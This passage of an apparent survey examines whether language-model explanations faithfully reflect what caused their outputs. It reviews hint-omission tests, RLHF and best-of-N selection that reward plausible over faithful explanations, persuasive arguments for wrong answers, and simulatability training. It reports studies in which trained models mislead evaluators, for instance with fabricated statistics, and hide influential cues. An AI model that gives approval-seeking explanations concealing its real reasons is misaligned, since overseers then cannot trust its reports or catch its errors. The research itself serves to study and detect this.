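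Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP to get closer to the model's workings. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation by masking many combinations of words, and takes the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. If the contributions of the words in "the acting was terrible" are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.8 for the label and 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for the explanation, the score is 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47, where 1 would mean identical proportions. They note that this too measures self-consistency. CC-SHAP also shares the weakness of Admoni and colleagues' measure, since an explanation can draw on the right words and misdescribe their role.

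The objection is a good reason not to trust a pass, but a weaker reason to discount a failure. When a model answers 6 without a suggestion and 3 with it, the suggestion was a cause of the answer 3, whatever happened inside the model, so an explanation that doesn't mention it has left out a cause. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise the features that bias it and so couldn't be expected to report them. The omission would then not be deceptive, but the reader still wouldn't learn from the explanation that the suggestion affected the answer.

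Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any explanation in words has to leave out most of a model's computation. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. So the model had been using its reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

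They also separated two ways that a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and cₕ the reasoning it writes with the hint:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. If this raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

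This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the decision, but weaker evidence that it tells the reader everything that caused the decision. Writing "3! = 3" may well make a model more likely to answer 3, and would then show up as an indirect effect. The reader would see a step that affected the answer, but still not know about the suggestion that led the model to write it.

Their other argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava say that a steady rise with the number of attempts fits incomplete reporting but not explanations that are faithful only at random. However, the chance of at least one success always rises with more attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance over 16 attempts would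 be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would be only 15%, which could explain why the curves stayed nearly flat for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers. Users also normally see only one attempt.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning, and after the reasoning they predicted it better. So the activations contain information about hint use that a reader can't get from the text, which supports Parcalabescu and Frank's demand to look inside the model. However, a probe only detects information that correlates with using the hint, and someone has to know which influence to train it for. An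 unexpected shortcut, like the name Spielberg in a film review, would be much harder to find this way.

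## When human approval becomes the training target

WT5 learned by imitating people's explanations, and raters scored it only after training. Developers of current language models usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgements, or predictions of them, determine what the model learns. If the judgements concern explanations, RLHF pushes the model towards explanations that people approve of, whether or not those explanations are accurate about what caused the prediction.

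### From ratings to a reward

People first judge a sample of the model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives explanation y of input x a score r(x, y), and its training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the explanation the rater preferred. If the two scores are 2 and 0, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a rater would prefer the first. Developers then train the explaining model to increase

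E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

which is the average score of its explanations minus a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the model as it was before this stage. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged, generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish what the developer wants, what people approve of when their time is limited, and what the reward model predicts they will approve of. Training directly increases only this predicted approval.

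The fact-checking study by Feher and colleagues shows how good such predictions can be. They collected ratings of 2,621 explanations from 41 crowd workers, three for each explanation. The correlation of around 0.7 that their networks reached for contradiction and hallucination is a Matthews correlation, calculated from the numbers of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

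MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because few explanations had these faults. Only 135 of the 2,621 contradicted themselves, so a network that always predicted "no contradiction" would be right 95% of the time but have an MCC of 0. A network could get an MCC of about 0.7 on 1,000 explanations, 50 of them contradictory, by correctly flagging 35 of the 50 and wrongly flagging 15 others.

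The networks did much worse on the more subjective questions. For convincingness, they were only slightly better than the baseline. For overall quality, their errors were not significantly smaller than those from always guessing the average rating, although their ranking of the explanations agreed mildly with the raters'.

Even the figure of 0.7 needs some care. The workers often disagreed, so Feher and colleagues dropped those who agreed least with the others and used ChatGPT to break ties about contradiction and hallucination. The networks therefore learned to predict some ratings that ChatGPT had decided. Feher and colleagues had too few ratings to train their explanation generator on them, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

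A generator trained this way could exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the raters' preferences. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with the automatic scores on a public leaderboard for question answering. The scores correlated poorly with human ratings and became less informative about those ratings as researchers kept competing for higher scores.

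### What the rater cannot see

Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' main limitation, which is that they can't see the computation. For example, a classifier labels the earlier review "Spielberg directs a moving story" positive. The approval rates in this example are made up.

| Explanation | Raters who approve | If the classifier relied on "spielberg" | If the classifier relied on "moving" |
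|---|---|---|---|
| The story is moving. | 90% | unfaithful | faithful |
| The review contains the name Spielberg. | 20% | faithful | unfaithful |

The raters give the same answers for both classifiers, so the reward is the same too.

Suppose the classifier relies on the word "spielberg" and 80% of its explanations cite that word. With best-of-16, the chance that at least one of the 16 explanations cites the moving story instead is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, and the reward model will pick that one. The classifier still relies on the name, but readers see an explanation that cites it only about 3% of the time.

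Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, produced a real version of this conflict. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In another task, they asked the model to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and told it to avoid stereotypes. They selected responses using an existing reward model, which sees only the prompt and the response. On the algebra problems, the reward model scored correct answers lower if the reasoning admitted using the solution.

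To measure how much the model depended on each cue, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one and the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

| | Algebra, no selection | Algebra, best of 16 | Pronouns, no selection | Pronouns, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (algebra) or stereotyped (pronouns) | 75.2% | 93.6% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Percentage points due to the cue | 18.8 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 20.9 |
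| Responses that acknowledge the cue | 2.7% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The pronoun results are more worrying than the algebra results. Selection increased the effect of the profession by 13 points but acknowledgements by only 7. The algebra results are weaker evidence than the jump in accuracy suggests, because accuracy also rose without the solution, from 56.4% to 78.6%. Selection therefore mostly found better answers and didn't increase the model's dependence on the solution. Acknowledgements were also so rare to begin with that they could hardly fall.

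Ferreira and colleagues also used the reward models' rankings to train the model itself. In seven of eight comparisons, the cue had a larger effect after training, while acknowledgements increased by less or decreased.

### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a coding model of the same size to write short programs. For the question-answering task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on the general preferences of chatbot users.

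They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes per question and ten per program. The last two columns cover only cases the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
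|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When the reward was learned from judgements of arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

Before training, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended it by defending the other, or made up evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had fabricated.

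A model trained on correctness itself misled people much less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people over ten minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had seen that evaluators mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own. The programming result is therefore only indirectly about human ratings.

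The experiment used small models from 2024 and compared approval with correctness, not faithfulness. It does show that training can lead models to exploit weaknesses in human judgement without anyone intending it. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right, even with the passage available to check, is unlikely to judge any better whether an explanation is faithful when there is nothing to check it against.

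### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Other researchers have skipped the training and asked language models directly for persuasive explanations. Their experiments show what kinds of explanation people would reward.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, took 500 commonsense questions and selected a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the right one. They told three models to convince an audience that this answer was "definitely correct". Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was, choosing 1, 3 or 5, before and after seeing the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, a little over half a standard deviation. The increases for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5 (3.74 to 3.84) were statistically significant but tiny.

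The comparison between models is doubtful because the "before" ratings differed by up to 0.78, more than any explanation changed them. Those ratings were for the same answers without explanations, so they should have been about the same for all three models. The workers who rated GPT-4's explanations may have been stricter, which would also have left their ratings more room to rise.

Ajwani and colleagues used another model to identify persuasion strategies in the explanations. On the commonsense questions, it labeled 79% of GPT-4's explanations as presenting evidence selectively. On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, it labeled over 90% as reframing the question. In one pair, the premise describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and the hypothesis says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The premise implies the hypothesis, but GPT-4's defense of the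 label "neutral" was that the hypothesis leaves out details such as the boys' clothes. Ajwani and colleagues expect explanations of correct answers to use the same strategies, so finding a strategy in an explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for right answers as well as wrong ones. They took 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, two datasets about everyday situations. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. For a question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the dataset's answer is "bedroom". The argument for it was that a bedroom is private, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

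Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings and the gap between right and wrong answers.

| Arguments shown | Social IQA: right / wrong | Gap | CommonsenseQA: right / wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 / 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 / 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 / 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 / 2.86 | 1.05 |
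| Against the answer | 2.72 / 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 / 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 / 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 / 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, by 0.47 and 0.45 points, and right answers seem slightly less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people suspect an obvious answer is in doubt when someone argues for it. Together, these effects reduced the gap between right and wrong answers by over 40%. Arguments against an answer had a larger effect on right answers, lowering their ratings by more than a point.

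The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other raters, which could account for some of the changes. It can't account for the difference between ratings given with arguments for and against, since both of those sets were new. For wrong answers, that difference was 0.96 points on Social IQA and 0.90 on CommonsenseQA. The arguments had this effect even though they were only a few sentences long and contained no new facts about the situation, and people usually need no help with questions like these.

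In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used harder questions, taken from the academic benchmark MMLU. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the answer. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants also gave the main reason for each rating, and they cited the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong.

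| | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason: the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Main reason: the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that people who rely on the explanation can't detect wrong answers. But participants gave their reasons after seeing the answers. Those who noticed a mistake would probably have cited their own knowledge, leaving the first row mostly to people who hadn't noticed one. Across all questions, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale. That difference is still small, and it reversed for hard questions and for medicine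 and business, where people most need help from an explanation.

The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. Fan and colleagues had also filtered out the explanations that a language model rated least trustworthy. The most persuasive explanations generally combined statistics, citations or equations with a neutral tone, while flattery and empathy usually did less well. A rater who watches for obvious manipulation would therefore miss the most persuasive explanations.

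All three experiments bear on faithfulness as well as correctness. The researchers chose the answers and the models only defended them, so the explanations couldn't be accounts of why a model had decided on an answer, yet people often found them convincing.

### The case against plausibility as a goal

In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that developers should not train explanation methods to be plausible or evaluate them by their plausibility. This is partly because, as Jacovi and Goldberg described, a judge may trust a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning.

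Jin and colleagues also make an argument about faithful explanations. When people explain their decisions to each other, a good explanation is a sign of a good decision, and a strange one is a reason to check. This is useful only if wrong decisions tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its explanations are plausible for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones have plausible explanations, so a plausible explanation raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 92%, and an implausible one lowers it to 36%.

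Now suppose that training makes 95% of the explanations plausible in both cases. An answer with a plausible explanation then has an 80% chance of being right, which the user already knew. The explanations are all at least as likely to please as before, but they no longer help anyone find the mistakes. Jin and colleagues point out that a person who can't tell when to overrule a model will do no better with it than the model does alone. The study of film reviews by Strout and colleagues may offer a small example, because when the classifier trained to please people mislabeled a review, its highlights tended to support the wrong label.

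Jin and colleagues would therefore evaluate explanations by how closely their plausibility tracks the quality of the decisions. They would still measure plausibility, as a proxy for how a person would read the explanation, but would not maximise it.

Jin and colleagues also deny that making explanations plausible makes a model easier to understand. In one of their studies, neurosurgeons saw a model's grading of a brain tumour alongside heatmaps of the scans. The neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that missed part of the important area to ones that marked areas outside it, because they could fill in the reasoning behind the former themselves. Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmap should have described what was significant about each area. In their comparison, an alien should learn to speak our language but doesn't have to say exactly what we would have said.

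### Explanations that people can use

The usual reply is that an explanation has to be useful to someone. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats usefulness as the ultimate goal and plausibility as a requirement for understanding an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Schuff and colleagues add that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them.

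There is good reason to want explanations that people can follow, but their approval should not be used to measure usefulness. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids and rated it more helpful and trustworthy, but performed significantly better with the other. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) presents a rubric that lets evaluators mark an explanation down if its evidence seems implausible, but acknowledges the concern that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception.

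Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose judging language models' explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They suggest giving some people an explanation and others none, then comparing how accurate their decisions are, how long they take, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Researchers could also test whether people without technical training know when to trust a model, overrule it or ask for a human review. This would be a clear improvement on asking whether an explanation is convincing, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would count against the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not test their proposal.

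They also suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. A medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But in Palta and colleagues' study, raters who saw arguments on both sides distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than raters who saw no arguments. The idea may work better in medicine, because doctors can check clinical evidence in a way that those raters couldn't check a general remark about bedrooms, but someone would need to test it.

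Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and say that usefulness should complement faithfulness rather than replace it. How much faithfulness matters depends on the action. A doctor choosing a treatment can use a sound argument even if it was not the model's real reason, but a developer repairing the film-review classifier needs to know the real reason.

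## Training explanations to match the model's behaviour

Raters can't see what caused a prediction, so a reward for faithful explanations has to be based on the model's own behaviour. Some researchers reward simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Others measure which parts of the input influenced the output and reward explanations that cite them.

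In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested several kinds of explanation for simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Very few clearly helped, and people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

### Training an explainer and a reader together

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat explanation as communication. An explainer selects a few words from a text that a classifier has labelled. A reader, which is a simple word-count model, predicts the classifier's label from those words alone. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

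They first used this score to compare existing methods, and attention did well. On IMDb, the reader matched the classifier 93.1% of the time when given the ten words with the highest attention weights, 86.3% with the top ten by gradient × input, and 67.3% with ten random words.

They then trained an explainer and a reader together to minimise

−log p(ŷ | m) + λ‖h̃ − h‖²

where ŷ is the classifier's label and m is the set of selected words. The first term is small when the reader can recover the label from the words. In the second, h is the classifier's internal vector and h̃ is the explainer's prediction of it, so this term pushes the explainer to take account of what happened inside the classifier.

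Two networks trained together could develop a code, such as "the" for negative and "of" for positive. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned such common words from the explanations. They also limited how often the explainer saw the classifier's label, to 20% of cases by the end of training.

Two annotators guessed the labels of 200 IMDb reviews and 200 SNLI pairs from the selected words, shown in shuffled order, to test whether people could use the explanations. For SNLI, they also saw the whole hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched the classifier's label.

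| Explainer | IMDb, people | IMDb, trained reader | SNLI, people | SNLI, trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Highest attention weights | 89.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Trained with the reader | 96.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

On IMDb, the trained explainer was the best of the three, although it selected an average of only 2.7 words per review and the others selected five. On SNLI, it was nearly as good for the trained reader but the worst of the three for people, most likely because the two networks had developed a code. Banning common words doesn't prevent this, because a word like "dog" can also stand for "contradiction" if the reader has learned to treat it that way.

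The IMDb result doesn't show that the explanations were faithful either. Even if the classifier relied on Spielberg's name, the explainer could select "moving" and people would guess the label correctly. The second term in the objective doesn't rule this out, since a network can predict the classifier's decision without selecting the words that led to it. Treviso and Martins describe communication success as a criterion for how plausible an explanation is, which seems right.

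### Taking the explanation away

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object that Treviso and Martins let the reader see the explanation while guessing the classifier's label. An explanation that simply encoded the label would then earn a perfect score. Pruthi and colleagues instead give a student network the classifier's labels and explanations only during training. The student then has to predict the classifier's labels for new texts without explanations.

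The student model has been compared to a graduate school applicant who studies past admissions decisions. An explanation such as "We received far too many applications" reveals that the school rejected a candidate, but it doesn't help the applicant predict the next decision. Similarly, an explanation that only encodes the label of an old text doesn't help the student predict labels for new texts.

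To check the method, they used people's labels and highlights for film reviews in place of a classifier's. Trained on 600 reviews, the student matched 75.5% of the people's labels without highlights and 81.5% when training also pulled its attention towards the highlights. The student did worse the more they corrupted the highlights, so the measure responds to the quality of an explanation.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a training target. They leave the classifier unchanged and train only an explainer, which produces a heatmap by combining the classifier's attention heads. Each head has a learned weight, and many of these weights end up at zero. Training alternates between two steps:

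- The student minimises L_sim + β L_expl. The first term penalises it for disagreeing with the classifier's labels, and the second for attending to different words from those in the explainer's heatmap.
- The explainer adjusts its weights to lower the updated student's L_sim on other texts, for which the student gets no explanations.

The explainer therefore improves only if what the student learns from its heatmaps carries over to new texts. Fernandes and colleagues tested the explainer on a transformer that classified IMDb reviews. The table shows how often, in percent, the students agreed with the classifier after learning from 500, 1,000 or 2,000 reviews.

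| Explanations during training | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Average attention, all layers | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Average attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention with trained head weights | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

Students that learned from the trained explainer with 500 reviews did better than students that had 2,000 reviews and no explanations. The trained explainer's heatmaps were also closer to people's highlights than the other heatmaps were, although it was trained without any human highlights.

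The gain is large, but it could come from students learning the task rather than learning to imitate the classifier. The classifier labelled 91% of the reviews correctly, so a student that labelled every review correctly would agree with it 91% of the time. The best students' agreement was only slightly higher than that. A heatmap that marks "terrible" helps a student learn to recognise bad reviews, whether or not the classifier relied on that word. Agreement on the reviews that the classifier got wrong would be a better test of whether the students had learned to imitate it.

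### Explanations that give away the label

Written explanations have the same problem in a more obvious form. An observer who reads "the reviewer hated the film" can predict the label "negative" without learning anything about the classifier. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this leakage and counts an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. By this definition, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

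Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good argument for an answer usually makes the answer obvious. But it makes the observer's accuracy almost meaningless as a measure of quality. They therefore calculate how much each explanation helps beyond the input:

gain = 1[correct given input and explanation] − 1[correct given input only]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. They average the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the mean of the two averages. They call the result the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score.

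Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%. On the other 10, it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, from 78% to 95%, but the LAS score is only (20 − 10) / 2, or 5. The 10 non-leaking explanations count as much as the other 90, so the model can't get a high score just by restating its answers.

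The observer was a 220-million-parameter T5 model. The table compares human explanations with those from two kinds of trained model. One is similar to WT5, and the other generates an argument for every possible answer and then chooses among them.

| Explanations | CoS-E: observer's accuracy | CoS-E: LAS | e-SNLI: observer's accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
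| Label and explanation, as in WT5 | 92.3 | −1.3 | 99.97 | 4.3 |
| An argument for each answer | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |

On CoS-E, the WT5-like explanations led to higher accuracy than the human ones, but after the adjustment they did not help. The trained models' scores have margins of error of three to five points, so the differences on e-SNLI mean little.

Hase and colleagues also collected 902 crowd-worker ratings of explanations. The ratings were not clearly related to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the label. This gives reason to doubt WT5's high ratings, because raters asked whether an explanation supports a label may mostly notice whether it points to that label.

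They then trained models to produce explanations that help the observer without leaking, by minimising

−α log p(ŷ | x, e) + (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)

where x is the input, e the explanation, ŷ the model's output and α a weight between the two terms. The loss falls when an observer who sees both the input and the explanation can predict the output, and rises when the explanation is enough by itself.

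The results were modest. For the WT5-like model on CoS-E, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% of explanations, and LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, though that rise could be chance. Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1, and the explanations in that case still confused the observer on balance. A version that used reinforcement learning was unstable.

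LAS depends heavily on the observer, too. Three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 examples, and their scores for individual explanations correlated with T5's at only 0.29. A more basic limitation is that the observer predicts the output for the same input the explanation is about. "The story is moving" helps an observer predict "positive" even if the classifier relied on Spielberg's name, and adjusting for leakage doesn't change that. That explanation and one citing Spielberg's name lead to different predictions only when the input changes.

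### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers on altered inputs. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, given a short description, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a question about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Both times, it was given the first model's original answer.

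Many earlier tests inserted random words or had a language model edit the text, which can produce descriptions that make no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues instead took both questions in each pair from existing datasets, choosing pairs that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They used 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, which also covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

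Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, and the score is 30%. Averaged over five predicting models, the scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, including those from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then leading models. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models.

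Some of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would give a score of only 77.8%. Its actual score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

For the ten models in the table of misleading explanations, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. One example involves a self-driving car that will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay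 on course again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

A model could do well on this test without having any information about its own reasoning. If its explanation is that chest pain and high cholesterol suggest heart disease, an observer can use that medical knowledge to predict the answers of any competent model. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing the model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same original answer.

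| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than one swapped in from another model, by a statistically significant margin. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the swapped explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit is not specific to the model that wrote the explanation. The explanations could still be true, since two models that give the same answer may well have used the same criteria.

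Mayne and colleagues suggest using their measure as a training incentive, as Hase and Potts do with a similar one. Judging by the table, a reward based on the gain over another model's explanation would target self-knowledge much more directly than one based on the total gain. Training could change a model's answers as well as its explanations. A model that diagnosed heart disease from age alone would be easy to explain faithfully, but its diagnoses would be less accurate.

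### Rewarding sentences that preserve the label

The alternative to an observer is to measure influence directly and reward explanations that agree with the measurement. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, did this for highlights. Their model, based on BERT, scores each sentence of a document and uses those scores in predicting the label. It learns from correct labels and human highlights, and they added three further training targets:

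- *Faithfulness.* The model makes one prediction from the selected sentences alone and another from the remaining sentences. The reward is the number of labels the selected sentences preserve, minus the number the remaining sentences preserve, minus a penalty for selecting too many or too few.
- *Data consistency.* Masking a few random words should not change the sentence scores much.
- *Confidence indication.* It should be possible to work out the model's confidence in its label from the sentence scores.

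The experiments used film reviews, MultiRC, and FEVER, in which the model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The table shows how often the model gave the same label when it saw only the selected sentences, and how often it did so when it saw only the other sentences. The first rate should be high and the second low.

| Dataset | Selected sentences only, without / with reward | Other sentences only, without / with reward |
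|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.1% / 97.4% | 85.1% / 83.6% |
| MultiRC | 81.7% / 82.3% | 69.2% / 67.0% |
| Film reviews | 94.8% / 96.6% | 92.2% / 91.3% |

The 12-point improvement on FEVER is less impressive given that the model still gave the same label 83.6% of the time without any of the selected sentences (last column). This is partly because FEVER documents often contain several pieces of evidence. But the model could also often predict the label from the claim alone, with an F1 of 75.6, compared with 89.3 when it had the document too. When a label depends only on the claim, any selection of sentences will preserve it, so the explanation passes the test for sufficiency even though the document played no part in the decision.

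The faithfulness reward reduced this reliance on the claim only slightly, from 75.6 to 73.4. A model can also meet the other two targets without giving faithful explanations. If it always highlighted the first sentence, it would be perfectly consistent, and its sentence scores can reflect its confidence regardless of which sentences they are assigned to.

Adding these targets improved agreement with human highlights by at most 1.3 points and label F1 by up to 2.6. When Atanasova and colleagues removed the human highlights from training and kept all three targets, agreement on FEVER was 57.3, compared with 93.9 for the model trained on highlights. They conclude that models need human highlights to learn to predict for the right reasons. They may be right, but low agreement with people doesn't show that the model's highlights differ from what it used. Atanasova and colleagues tested each model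 only on new examples from the dataset it had trained on, so there is no evidence that the improvements carry over to other tasks.

### Explanations built from the most influential word

Language models can learn from constructed examples of faithful explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2. They used a form of leave-one-out, replacing each word of a text in turn with a placeholder. The explanation was the word whose replacement most lowered the probability of the model's own label. In "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". They trained models to explain themselves in three styles: naming the word, blanking it out of the sentence, or changing it so that the label would change, as in "I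 love waking up early". They trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples to preserve its other skills.

An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text according to it changed the model's label. The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations from the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training. Sentiment140 consists of tweets labelled positive or negative.

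| Style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
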